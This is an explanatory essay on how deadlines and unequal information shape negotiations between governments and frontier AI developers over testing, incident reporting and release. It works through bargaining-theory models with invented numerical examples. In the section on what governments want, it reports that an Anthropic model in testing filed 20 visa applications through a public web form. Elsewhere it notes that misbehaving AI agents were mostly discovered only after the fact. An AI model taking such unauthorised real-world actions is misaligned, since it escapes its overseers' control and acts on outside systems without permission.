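# How Time Pressure and Unequal Information Shape Negotiations over AI Safety

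## Who bargains over AI safety, and over what

Negotiations over AI safety cover how companies build, test and release powerful AI models, and who gets to see the results. Most of these companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They negotiate with ministries, security agencies and public testing institutes, and sometimes with each other. The United States has no licensing system for AI models, so the parties settle much of the safety policy there by negotiation. They often work under a deadline, and the developers usually know far more about the models than anyone else involved.

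### Three kinds of talks

The best documented talks of 2026 were between a state and its companies. In May the White House drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily hand over advanced models for government tests before launch. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May because he thought the order "gets in the way". On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It allows up to 30 days, but this figure is not directly comparable with the draft's, because the draft counted days before public release and the signed order counts days before release to "other trusted partners", who get early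 access.

States also bargain with each other, often about companies based in only one of them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before their release. For a time the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to supply them, but it has dropped that request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Talks between the United States and China start from a worse position. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that Washington has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in 2026 has to work around both obstacles.

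Companies also negotiate with each other. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants developers to slow down together but has noted that such a pact could breach antitrust law without a government waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of agreeing to hold back their products.

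The Accord, a pact between a state and six companies, is weakly worded almost everywhere. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment pointed out that the companies merely "believe" they "should" adopt controls and audits. They use "will" only when promising to meet with one another.

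### What they trade

Governments, and sometimes rivals, mainly want five things from a developer:

- Testing access. Before the 2026 order, the US standards agency NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not open the test results to the public.
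- Incident warnings. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had filed 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. The next day a new White House task force called such reporting an obligation, but named no penalty, as Aydogan (2026) wrote in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.
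- Limits on use, meaning who may use a model and for what. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which it says can exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace, to a closed group of companies. Such limits can bind a government customer too, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over in 2026.
- Publication of safety findings. OpenAI publishes measurements of how far AI speeds up its own research, and in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argued that the law should require all labs to do so.
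- A slower pace of development, which is the hardest to get, since a developer that slows down alone may simply fall behind.

In return, companies can get contracts, market access, lighter rules or a better reputation. The signed order explicitly promises lighter rules, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The European Union bargains with market access instead, because its AI Act puts binding duties on the most powerful models. Contracts are a less explicit inducement. TechTarget doubted whether the American review would really be voluntary for vendors that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. A company that takes part may also get closer security cooperation with defence agencies, as the Congressional Research Service observed, but it would face more probing questions about its training data and its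 own attempts to break its models.

### A small example: twenty more days of testing

In an invented case, a developer has finished a model and plans to give the regulator 10 days with it before release. The regulator wants 30. Each extra day costs the developer $1 million in lost sales, and the regulator estimates that each extra day prevents $3 million of harm. The regulator cannot pay the developer cash, but it can offer a contract or relief from some paperwork.

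The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if the talks fail. Here, the regulator gets its 10 days, the model goes on sale as planned and nobody gets a contract. This determines each side's *reservation value*, the worst terms it would still accept. The developer needs at least $20 million worth of benefits for the 20 extra days, and the regulator would give up to $60 million. The $40 million gap is the *surplus*, which is what a deal gives both sides together beyond their disagreement points. Any price between $20 million and $60 million leaves both better off, and they bargain over where in that range to settle.

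Suppose a foreign government offers the developer a contract worth $25 million to it after costs, on condition that it leaves these talks. This offer is an *outside option*, something a side can get by leaving the talks. The developer will now need at least $45 million to stay. A deal is still possible, but the regulator has lost most of the range it could bargain over. If the foreign offer were worth $45 million, the developer would want at least $65 million, and the regulator would do better to let the developer leave.

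Delay also costs both sides money. If the developer holds back its release during the talks, it loses $7 million a week. The regulator loses perhaps $500,000 a week on idle testers. These are their *costs of delay*, what a side loses for each period without an agreement. Three weeks of argument would cost the two sides $22.5 million, more than half of the surplus, and the developer would bear nearly all of it.

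Which side can better withstand a delay depends on the *default rule*, which is what takes effect by law or contract if a deadline passes without a deal. If release needs no permit, the developer can launch the model on schedule, and the regulator loses its chance to act before release. If the law forbids release without clearance, the model stays unreleased, and the developer's disagreement point drops from a launch on schedule to no launch at all. The default rule makes this difference even though each day of delay prevents the same harm and loses the same sales in both cases.

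Much of the fight over the American order was about the default, meaning what happens if a developer refuses a review. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP account in Gulf News, reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, although the draft, like the later order, ruled out a licensing requirement. He worried more about a future default rule than about the number of days. Developers are also less free now than the order suggests. The administration has at least once required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer that refuses a review cannot be sure the government will leave it alone.

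So far both sides have known all the numbers. In practice the daily loss of $1 million is *private information*, something relevant to the deal that one side knows and the other does not. The developer has an incentive to claim that it loses $2.5 million a day, which would raise its apparent minimum from $20 million to $50 million. A regulator that suspects a bluff may offer $30 million. The two sides can still settle if the developer was bluffing, but if the claim was true, the developer refuses and the talks fail, even though both sides would have accepted $55 million.

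### Where the time pressure comes from

Some deadlines come from law. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the testing framework with developers. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the October reporting rule, has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Officials and companies can plan around these dates, but negotiators cannot change them on their own.

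Other dates, such as a developer's launch day or the deadline in the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, come from one of the parties. That party can also move the date, so the other side has to guess whether it is firm. The White House had postponed the May signing several times before Trump canceled it on the scheduled day.

The third source is the speed of AI progress, which none of the negotiators controls. The usual measure is the "time horizon" of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tests models on tasks that people have also done, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every four months on the original chart. At that rate, the best models' time horizon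 grows by about 8% during a 14-day test, 19% during a 30-day test and 67% during a 90-day test. Developers understandably cared about the difference, since after 90 days a company could be releasing its model next to a rival's newer one that handles tasks two-thirds longer.

The four-month doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At 89 days, a 90-day test would span a full doubling. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Estimates of any single model's horizon are much less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from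 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A deeper problem is that the doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

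Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that company data on real work show shorter horizons and slower growth than the chart. Even in the data he relies on, though, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents at OpenAI finished on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The doubling time gives negotiators a fair idea of how quickly a test result on coding or similar tasks becomes outdated, but it is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job.

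### What a party may not know

Negotiators may lack information about what a model can do, what a safeguard costs, or what the other side intends. Developers usually know more about the first two.

AI companies know more about capabilities because they have the models first. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the strongest models often run inside the company for some time before anyone outside can try them. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 it had published with an earlier model, and the difference came from models not yet released,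 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave outsiders its conclusion but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

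Governments could close part of this gap with their own testers, but the United States has few. The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). More broadly, Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.

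A developer can know more than a regulator about an AI system and still not know enough to judge its safety. Anthropic's researchers, like METR's, were quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observed that companies had discovered nearly all of the year's cases of misbehaving AI agents only after they happened. A regulator who assumes that the developer is hiding a clear answer may be wrong, because there may not be one yet.

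The cost of a safeguard is easier for a developer to work out, since the lost sales, engineers' hours and computing time appear in its own accounts. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI would lose by shutting the agents off for safety reasons. A regulator can use the figure only because OpenAI chose to publish it, and cannot easily check it.

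Each side has to guess at the other's intentions. A developer cannot tell whether a voluntary test will later become a licensing requirement, and the Accord leaves room for later laws. The government, in turn, does not know whether a company will keep its promise once a rival launches something better. The government also has some information that developers lack. Under the June order, the threshold that makes a model subject to early review is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency helps to set it and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticised that arrangement because no outsider can catch a mistake. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may also enter the talks without knowing whether the framework covers its model.

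## Working out what delay costs each side

To judge whether each side can wait, a negotiator needs to estimate what that side will have if the talks fail and what it loses each week they continue. John Nash's 1950 bargaining model deals with failure, and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model deals with delay.

### The Nash solution

Nash assumed two rational and equally skilled bargainers who know each other's payoffs. Each side's gain is the value it places on the deal minus the value it places on its disagreement point. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. If both sides count their gains in money and neither minds risk, the two gains are equal.

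In the earlier example of twenty more days of testing, the developer needed at least $20 million and the regulator would pay up to $60 million. At a price of P million dollars, the developer gains P − 20 and the regulator gains 60 − P. The product of these gains is largest at $40 million, where each side gains $20 million. If a better disagreement point raised the developer's minimum to $30 million, the price would rise to $45 million, so the price rises by half of any such increase in the minimum.

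Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the split in Nash's model depends on how each side feels about gambles between a good deal and no deal. If the regulator is so afraid of ending up with nothing that it values its gain at the square root of the money, the price rises to about $46.7 million. Nash's model leaves out time, so a regulator with a launch date approaching needs a model that includes it.

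### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), one side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one period later. They can bargain for as long as they like, but the deal loses value with each period of delay. Let d be the fraction of the value that a side keeps after one period, so a patient side has a d close to 1.

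*ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) begins with a negotiation of only two rounds. Side 1 makes an offer, and side 2 can refuse it and make the final one. In the final round side 2 can claim the whole surplus, since side 1 would otherwise get nothing. But after the delay, the surplus is worth only a fraction of its original value to side 2, written d2. Side 1 can therefore offer side 2 that fraction at the start, and side 2 will accept. Side 2 gets half of the surplus if it keeps half of the value after a delay, and 90% if it keeps 90%.

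With no last round, the same reasoning gives two equations. Let a be the share side 1 takes when it proposes, and b the share side 2 takes when it proposes. Each proposer leaves the other side exactly what waiting would be worth to it:

1 − a = d2 × b

1 − b = d1 × a

Solving them gives the first proposer's share:

a = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Suppose a patient side with d = 0.9 bargains with an impatient one with d = 0.5. If the patient side proposes first, it gets 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. If the impatient side proposes first, it gets 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%, which leaves 82% for the patient side. Two equally patient sides with d = 0.9 would split 53 to 47 in favour of whoever proposed first. Patience therefore matters far more here than going first.

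The advantage of going first disappears if the sides can answer each other almost instantly. The patient side in the example then gets 87% whoever makes the first offer. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) show that the second mover does better if both sides can publicly commit to a share before each round and committing to a larger share costs slightly more. A negotiator therefore should not give up much for the right to make the first offer.

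### Putting a number on patience

To estimate d, a negotiator first has to choose the length of a period, roughly the time a side needs to answer an offer, and then estimate how much of the deal's value is lost in that time. Suppose a developer must hold back its model until there is a deal, and nearly all its profit comes from the weeks before a rival catches up. With a ten-week lead, a week's delay loses it about a tenth of the value, so d is 0.9. With a two-week lead, d is 0.5. For a regulator, the value of a test result may fall as newer models appear. If it halves every four months, in line with the four-month doubling of METR's time horizon, the regulator keeps about 84% of the value after a month.

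Those figures apply when the model cannot go on sale without a deal. If the default rule lets the developer launch on schedule, it loses almost nothing by waiting, so its d is close to 1.

Some costs, such as salaries, add up at a fixed amount per week rather than shrinking the deal by a percentage. Rubinstein found that the result is then much more extreme. The side with the lower weekly cost takes the entire surplus if it proposes first, and if the side with the higher cost proposes first, it keeps only an amount equal to its opponent's weekly cost. In the testing example, a developer that held back its release lost $7 million a week and the regulator lost $500,000. The regulator would take the whole $40 million surplus if it opened, while the developer would keep only $500,000 if it opened. The regulator would still take everything by opening if it lost $6.9 million a week, which is hard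 to believe of any real negotiation. The fixed-cost model is useful for working out who is under more pressure, but not for setting a price.

### When another offer matters

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that an alternative offer, or outside option, changes the deal only if the side that has it would do better by taking it than by continuing to bargain. Otherwise, the other side can ignore the threat to leave. They therefore consider it a mistake to assume, as negotiators often do, that any alternative offer improves one's terms. This assumption underlies the usual calculation, which adds the offer's value to the disagreement point and splits what remains.

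In the testing example, two equally patient sides who answer each other quickly would settle at $40 million, which gives the developer a gain of $20 million. A foreign government then offers the developer a contract if it leaves the talks.

| Value of the foreign contract to the developer | Price if the sides add it to the disagreement point | Price if it counts only as an outside option |
|---|---|---|
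| No contract | $40 million | $40 million |
| $15 million | $47.5 million | $40 million |
| $25 million | $52.5 million | $45 million |
| $45 million | No deal | No deal |

The $15 million contract does not change the deal, because the developer already expects to gain $20 million from the regulator. The $25 million contract does change it, but the regulator only has to match that amount. In an experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, this prediction did well against the conventional one, in which the regulator would match the contract and then split the rest with the developer.

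The rule depends on when a side can walk out. Binmore and colleagues assume that a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has one last chance to keep it. If a side can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can call that offer final. A side that issues an ultimatum is trying to put itself in this position. Several outcomes are then possible, including some in which the other side believes the threat to leave and some in which it does not.

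### Money, staff, computing power and partners

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) treats the side that loses less without a deal as the more powerful, and by that standard a small agency can be stronger than a large company. The hypothetical developer that loses $7 million a week would lose $10 million in ten days, as much as the American federal testing centre gets in a year. If the law kept the model off the market until the two agreed, the centre could easily outwait the developer. But under the American order the developer can launch without a review, so the centre has limited time, and its small budget limits how much it can test in that time. Britain's institute has about eight times the money and can test more in the same number of days.

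Staff shortages also weaken a side, though less obviously, because it takes longer to prepare each counter-offer. Suppose a regulator and a developer are equally patient, and a deal keeps 95% of its value to each of them after each week of delay. The developer's lawyers need one week to draft a counter-offer, but the regulator's small office, which is negotiating with several companies at once, needs four. The regulator therefore loses almost 19% of the value by refusing an offer, while the developer loses only 5%. By Rubinstein's formula, the developer gets 82% of the surplus if it makes the first offer and 78% if the regulator does. If both sides needed one week, whichever made the first offer would get 51%. The regulator might gain more from hiring two more lawyers than from improving its argument.

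An agency that has to run its tests on the developer's machines can also lose days whenever the developer is slow to provide them. The developer can use computing power to measure what a pause would cost, as OpenAI's researchers did when they put a price on their coding agents.

A government ministry buying an AI service can turn to another supplier, but a safety institute that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous has no real outside option, because it can't find out by testing a rival's model. The developer, however, can offer early access to another country's institute and still tell its customers that an independent body has tested the model.

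### When waiting changes the balance

In Rubinstein's model, delay shrinks the surplus but doesn't change how strong each side is. In real talks, one side may be growing stronger. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that this can lead to a war that neither state wants, even if both know everything about each other. The rising state would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more later, but once it has that strength, it has every reason to do so. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

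Fearon's condition for when the declining state attacks is:

d × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − d)²

Here p1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p2 is its chance from the next period on, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting. Suppose the chance rises from 50% to 80%, d is 0.9, and a war costs the declining state as much as one year's control of everything in dispute. If the declining state fights now, it can expect the equivalent of four years' control. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most everything this year and a tenth of it each year after that, which is worth 1.9 years' control, so it fights.

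The declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. David Sacks's fear that the voluntary American review could become mandatory was similar. The government could not commit to never asking for more, so anyone who expected its demands to grow had reason to resist while the companies' influence was strong.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends the argument beyond war, to coups and to laws that politicians write to tie their successors' hands. Talks can fail whenever a side has some costly way to lock in a share now and its rival is gaining strength. They do fail if the shift in strength within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus. For two very patient sides, Powell's condition simplifies to:

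Δ × (1 − w) > w

Δ is the shift in the declining side's chance of winning, and w is the share of the value that a fight would waste.

Suppose a regulator could impose a crude emergency rule instead of negotiating. The rule would waste 20% of what is at stake, and the regulator has a 60% chance of winning the political fight over it, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the total. Next year, after the company has gained allies, the regulator's chance would be 30%. The company could then expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, from fighting, so a negotiated deal would leave the regulator at most 44%. Because that is less than 48%, the regulator should act now. If its chance would fall only to 40%, a deal next year could give it up to 52%, so it should keep talking.

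A large advantage from moving first can have the same effect, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If moving first adds f to a side's chance of winning and moving second subtracts f, Powell finds that no peaceful deal holds when 2f × (1 − w) > w. If the waste, w, is 20%, no peaceful deal holds once f exceeds 12.5 percentage points. A developer that can launch before an order arrives and a regulator that can issue the order before the launch may both be tempted to act first rather than keep negotiating.

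Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power between the two sides. In 1939 Finland refused to give up a few small islands that Stalin wanted, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell describes a later result by Fearon showing that the two sides never fight if strength changes smoothly with each piece of territory handed over, since they can then trade it bit by bit. Testing access can be divided in this way, starting with a few days on a limited version of the model, but a copy of the model weights can't be, because no one can be sure of getting it back.

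It is less clear how often power shifts fast enough for this to matter. Fearon doubted that fear of Russia's growth could have caused the First World War by itself, although it made German leaders more willing to risk war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large and rapid economic shifts between states are extremely rare. But the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem creates a serious risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. This reasoning is sound if a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in power. So far, though, the doubling every four months has been in what models can do on tests, and nobody has shown that bargaining strength grows at the same rate.

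### Why a lasting deal takes longer to reach

Fearon argued in a 1998 article that a long future together can make it harder for two sides to reach a deal, even though it lets each punish the other for cheating. The sides have to choose a deal before anyone can enforce it, and the longer it will last, the more it is worth fighting over the terms.

In his model there are only two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. They both hold out, at a cost, until one gives in. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is:

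(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

x − y is how much better a state's preferred deal is than the other deal, c1 and c2 are what the two states lose each year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The average wait is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If they care more about the future and r is 5%, the average wait doubles to two years, and they settle within a year about 39% of the time. States settle sooner when a deal will be short-lived, because they have less to gain from holding out.

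Fearon's cases loosely fit this pattern. Central banks quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets, while border disputes can last for decades. The United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass in the Uruguay Round of trade talks because each was waiting for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against settling the arms race for little in return because he thought the Soviet economy would give out first. He was estimating how much delay would hurt the Soviet Union, and it took more than thirty years to test that estimate.

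Fearon admits that he could not measure how much governments discount the future. Other factors, such as the complexity of trade rules, also slow talks. His result also requires either that few deals are possible or that the sides don't know each other's costs. If they know everything and can propose any compromise, they should agree at once, however long the deal will last. Still, a one-year testing scheme should be easier to settle than a permanent law with the same terms, and a negotiator who is short of time could offer the scheme first.

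However, a short or weak deal may not be worth much. When the sides do not think they can enforce an agreement, Fearon expects them to sign something vague or not bargain seriously at all. The weakly worded White House Accord looks like this kind of agreement.

### Where the assumptions fail

Binmore and colleagues warn that their theory is unlikely to offer more than background to writers of bargaining manuals. It assumes that both sides know the payoffs, so in the standard model they agree on the first offer. The White House postponed signing its order several times, so that assumption clearly failed there. If neither side knows how much the other loses from delay, each has a reason to understate its own loss, as Fearon argued in 1995, and a long standoff can then be rational.

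A negotiator can partly deal with this by trying a range of values. Suppose a regulator with d = 0.9 opens the talks and knows only that the developer's d is between 0.5 and 0.8. The regulator's share then ranges from 91% if the developer's d is 0.5 to 71% if it is 0.8. The regulator can't predict its exact share, but it knows it is in the stronger position. It would not know this if the range included values above 0.9.

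The terms also have to be finely divisible for patience to determine the outcome. Binmore and colleagues show that if two sides can split a dollar only into whole cents and lose less than 1% of its value per round, any split can be the outcome. Testing periods come in much larger steps. If officials and companies discuss only 14, 30 or 90 days and can reply within a day, they may settle on any of these for reasons unrelated to patience, such as which number someone mentioned first.

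The sides in Rubinstein's model also only wait between offers. Real developers can lobby, sue or release a smaller model, and governments can cancel contracts. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the sides act while they disagree, and found that long delays become possible even when both are fully rational and informed. How long the delays last depends on what the sides can do to each other in the meantime, not on how patient they are. For a standoff involving lawsuits and threats, a list of each side's possible moves may be more useful than an estimate of d.

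Bargaining over a single issue leaves out trades that would help both sides. Suppose the developer would pay $8 million to keep the test results confidential for three months, and the regulator would lose only $2 million by agreeing. Adding confidentiality to the deal on 20 extra days of testing raises the surplus from $40 million to $46 million. But it also gives the two sides another issue to negotiate, and in the testing example each week of talks costs them a combined $7.5 million. The extra issue is therefore worth adding only if they can settle it in less than six days.

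Finally, delay affects people within the same government or company differently. Fearon notes that leaders who need to win over their own agencies and interest groups may find it very costly to make a new offer, which can leave them stuck with an old one. Delay may also hurt people who aren't part of the negotiations. A developer's sales team loses money when a launch slips, while its safety researchers may welcome the extra weeks. An estimate of who can wait should therefore start with the people who can approve a deal and what they would personally lose from another month of talks.

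## Working out what each side knows and hides

Rubinstein's model leaves out private information. When one side knows something the other doesn't, a good deal can fail even if the less informed side bargains as well as it can.

### Making an offer without knowing the cost

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to monitor how customers use a new model. The monitoring is worth $10 million to the regulator. It costs the developer $2 million if its existing software can do the job and $8 million if not, and only the developer knows which. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is low. It can make one offer, and the developer will accept any payment that covers its cost.

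| Regulator's offer | Chance of a deal | Regulator's average gain | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 100% | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| $2 million | 60% | $4.8 million | $0 |
| The exact cost, if the regulator knew it | 100% | $5.6 million | $0 |

The regulator should offer $2 million, even though the developer will refuse four times out of ten and the two sides will then lose a deal with a surplus of $2 million. An offer of $8 million would always succeed, but most of the time it would be $6 million more than necessary. The low offer is the better choice whenever the chance that the developer's cost is low is above 25%.

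Economists call this *screening*, which means making an offer whose acceptance or refusal reveals what the other side knows. After a refusal, the regulator knows the cost is $8 million and will be tempted to offer more. A developer that expects this has a reason to refuse even if its cost is low. If it expects $8 million next week, and a week's delay takes 10% off its gain, it will turn down anything below $7.4 million today. So the low offer works only if the developer believes it is final.

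Knowing the cost in advance would raise the regulator's average gain from $4.8 million to $5.6 million, so it should pay up to $800,000 for an audit that was certain to reveal the cost. An audit that is right 90% of the time is worth $360,000, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing. If the 80% audit reported a high cost, there would still be a 27% chance that the cost was low. The regulator does better to offer $2 million whenever that chance is above 25%, so it would make the same offer whatever the auditor reported.

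The regulator can sometimes do better by offering two packages. Suppose the riskiest quarter of customers' requests accounts for $6 million of the $10 million benefit, and monitoring only those requests costs a quarter as much as monitoring everything. The regulator could offer $2 million for monitoring that quarter, or slightly more than $3.5 million for monitoring everything. A high-cost developer takes the small package, which just covers its cost. A low-cost developer would make $1.5 million on the small package and slightly more on the full one, so it takes the full one. The regulator always gets a deal and gains about $5.5 million on average.

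### Why the sides do not just tell each other

The regulator can't learn the developer's cost just by asking. A low-cost developer would gain by exaggerating, as in the testing example, so every developer would claim $8 million. This also hurts a developer whose cost really is $8 million.

Fearon made this argument about war in 1995. War is destructive, so some settlement should always leave both states better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10% of it. If both think the first state would win half the time, both would rather accept any split that gives it between 40% and 60% than fight. But if the first state puts its chance of winning at 70% and the second puts it at 40%, the first will demand at least 60% of the territory and the second will give up at most 50%.

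Such a disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the states could compare what they know and avoid the war. Fearon argued that each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that its rival does not prepare. In 1904 Russia's leaders refused to compromise with Japan, partly because they did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not easily have corrected them by explaining its war plan, because the plan relied on surprise.

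AI developers can have the same problem. If the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment really could help competitors, revealing the evidence most likely to convince outsiders would also have hurt Anthropic the most.

Fearon argued that a state can make its claim believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would not do, such as mobilising its army at great expense. Holding back a profitable model during talks might similarly convince a regulator that a developer cares a lot about the terms, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe.

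### When no procedure can save every deal

In the monitoring example, the regulator could have guaranteed a deal by paying $8 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in many negotiations there is no such way out. They considered one seller with a single object and one buyer, under these conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and the odds for the other side's value.
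- The two values are independent, and every value within each range is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Neither side minds risk, and each can stay out if it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. This holds whether the two sides haggle, exchange sealed bids or hire a mediator.

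Myerson and Satterthwaite could cover every procedure by studying only rules under which neither side gains by lying. For any set of rules, one can imagine a mediator who asks both sides for their true values and then does what they would have done for themselves. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its behaviour in the original talks. But each side will be honest only if it keeps part of the gain as a reward, and if every worthwhile sale goes through, these rewards add up to more than the sales produce.

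Suppose a developer's cost for a long test and the regulator's value for it could each be anything from zero to $100 million, with all amounts equally likely. Even the best possible procedure then produces a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25 million. In one procedure that does this well, both sides name a price at the same time and, if the regulator's is higher, settle halfway between the two. Both sides bluff a little. A developer with a cost of $40 million asks for $51.7 million and a regulator with a value of $60 million offers $48.3 million, so they make no deal and lose a surplus of $20 million. If the developer's cost is instead $20 million, as in the example of twenty more days of testing, it asks for $38.3 million and they settle at $43.3 million.

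About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail under this procedure, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible gains. To save every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to add $16.7 million per negotiation, which is as much as the average negotiation could produce.

A price fixed in advance does almost as well. If the regulator always offered $50 million for a long test and either side could decline, the two sides would get 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the gains if the median cost is below the median value. A fixed price also takes no time to negotiate, which matters if a launch date is close.

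Negotiations over AI safety often don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the monitoring example, the value is always higher than the cost, so the ranges don't overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only a few possible values, in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer. With a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile sale takes place. Testing time, unlike a single object, can be split into days. And the values may not be independent, because a dangerous model makes a test worth more to the regulator and probably more costly to the developer, whose launch could be delayed.

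The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that a better mediator would have saved a failed negotiation over AI, though it doesn't prove that any particular negotiation must fail.

### Ten-second negotiations in the laboratory

In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) tested what happens when only one side knows how much there is to share. They recruited 110 people, with an average age of 21, at two Californian universities. Half played the informed side throughout, and half played the uninformed side. Each played 120 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

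At the start of a round, the computer picked a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6, all equally likely, and showed it only to the informed player. The pair then had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's share. They could not talk, but each could move a marker along a scale of dollar amounts as often as they liked. If the two markers matched for 1.5 seconds, the pair had a deal and the informed player kept the rest. If time ran out, both got nothing.

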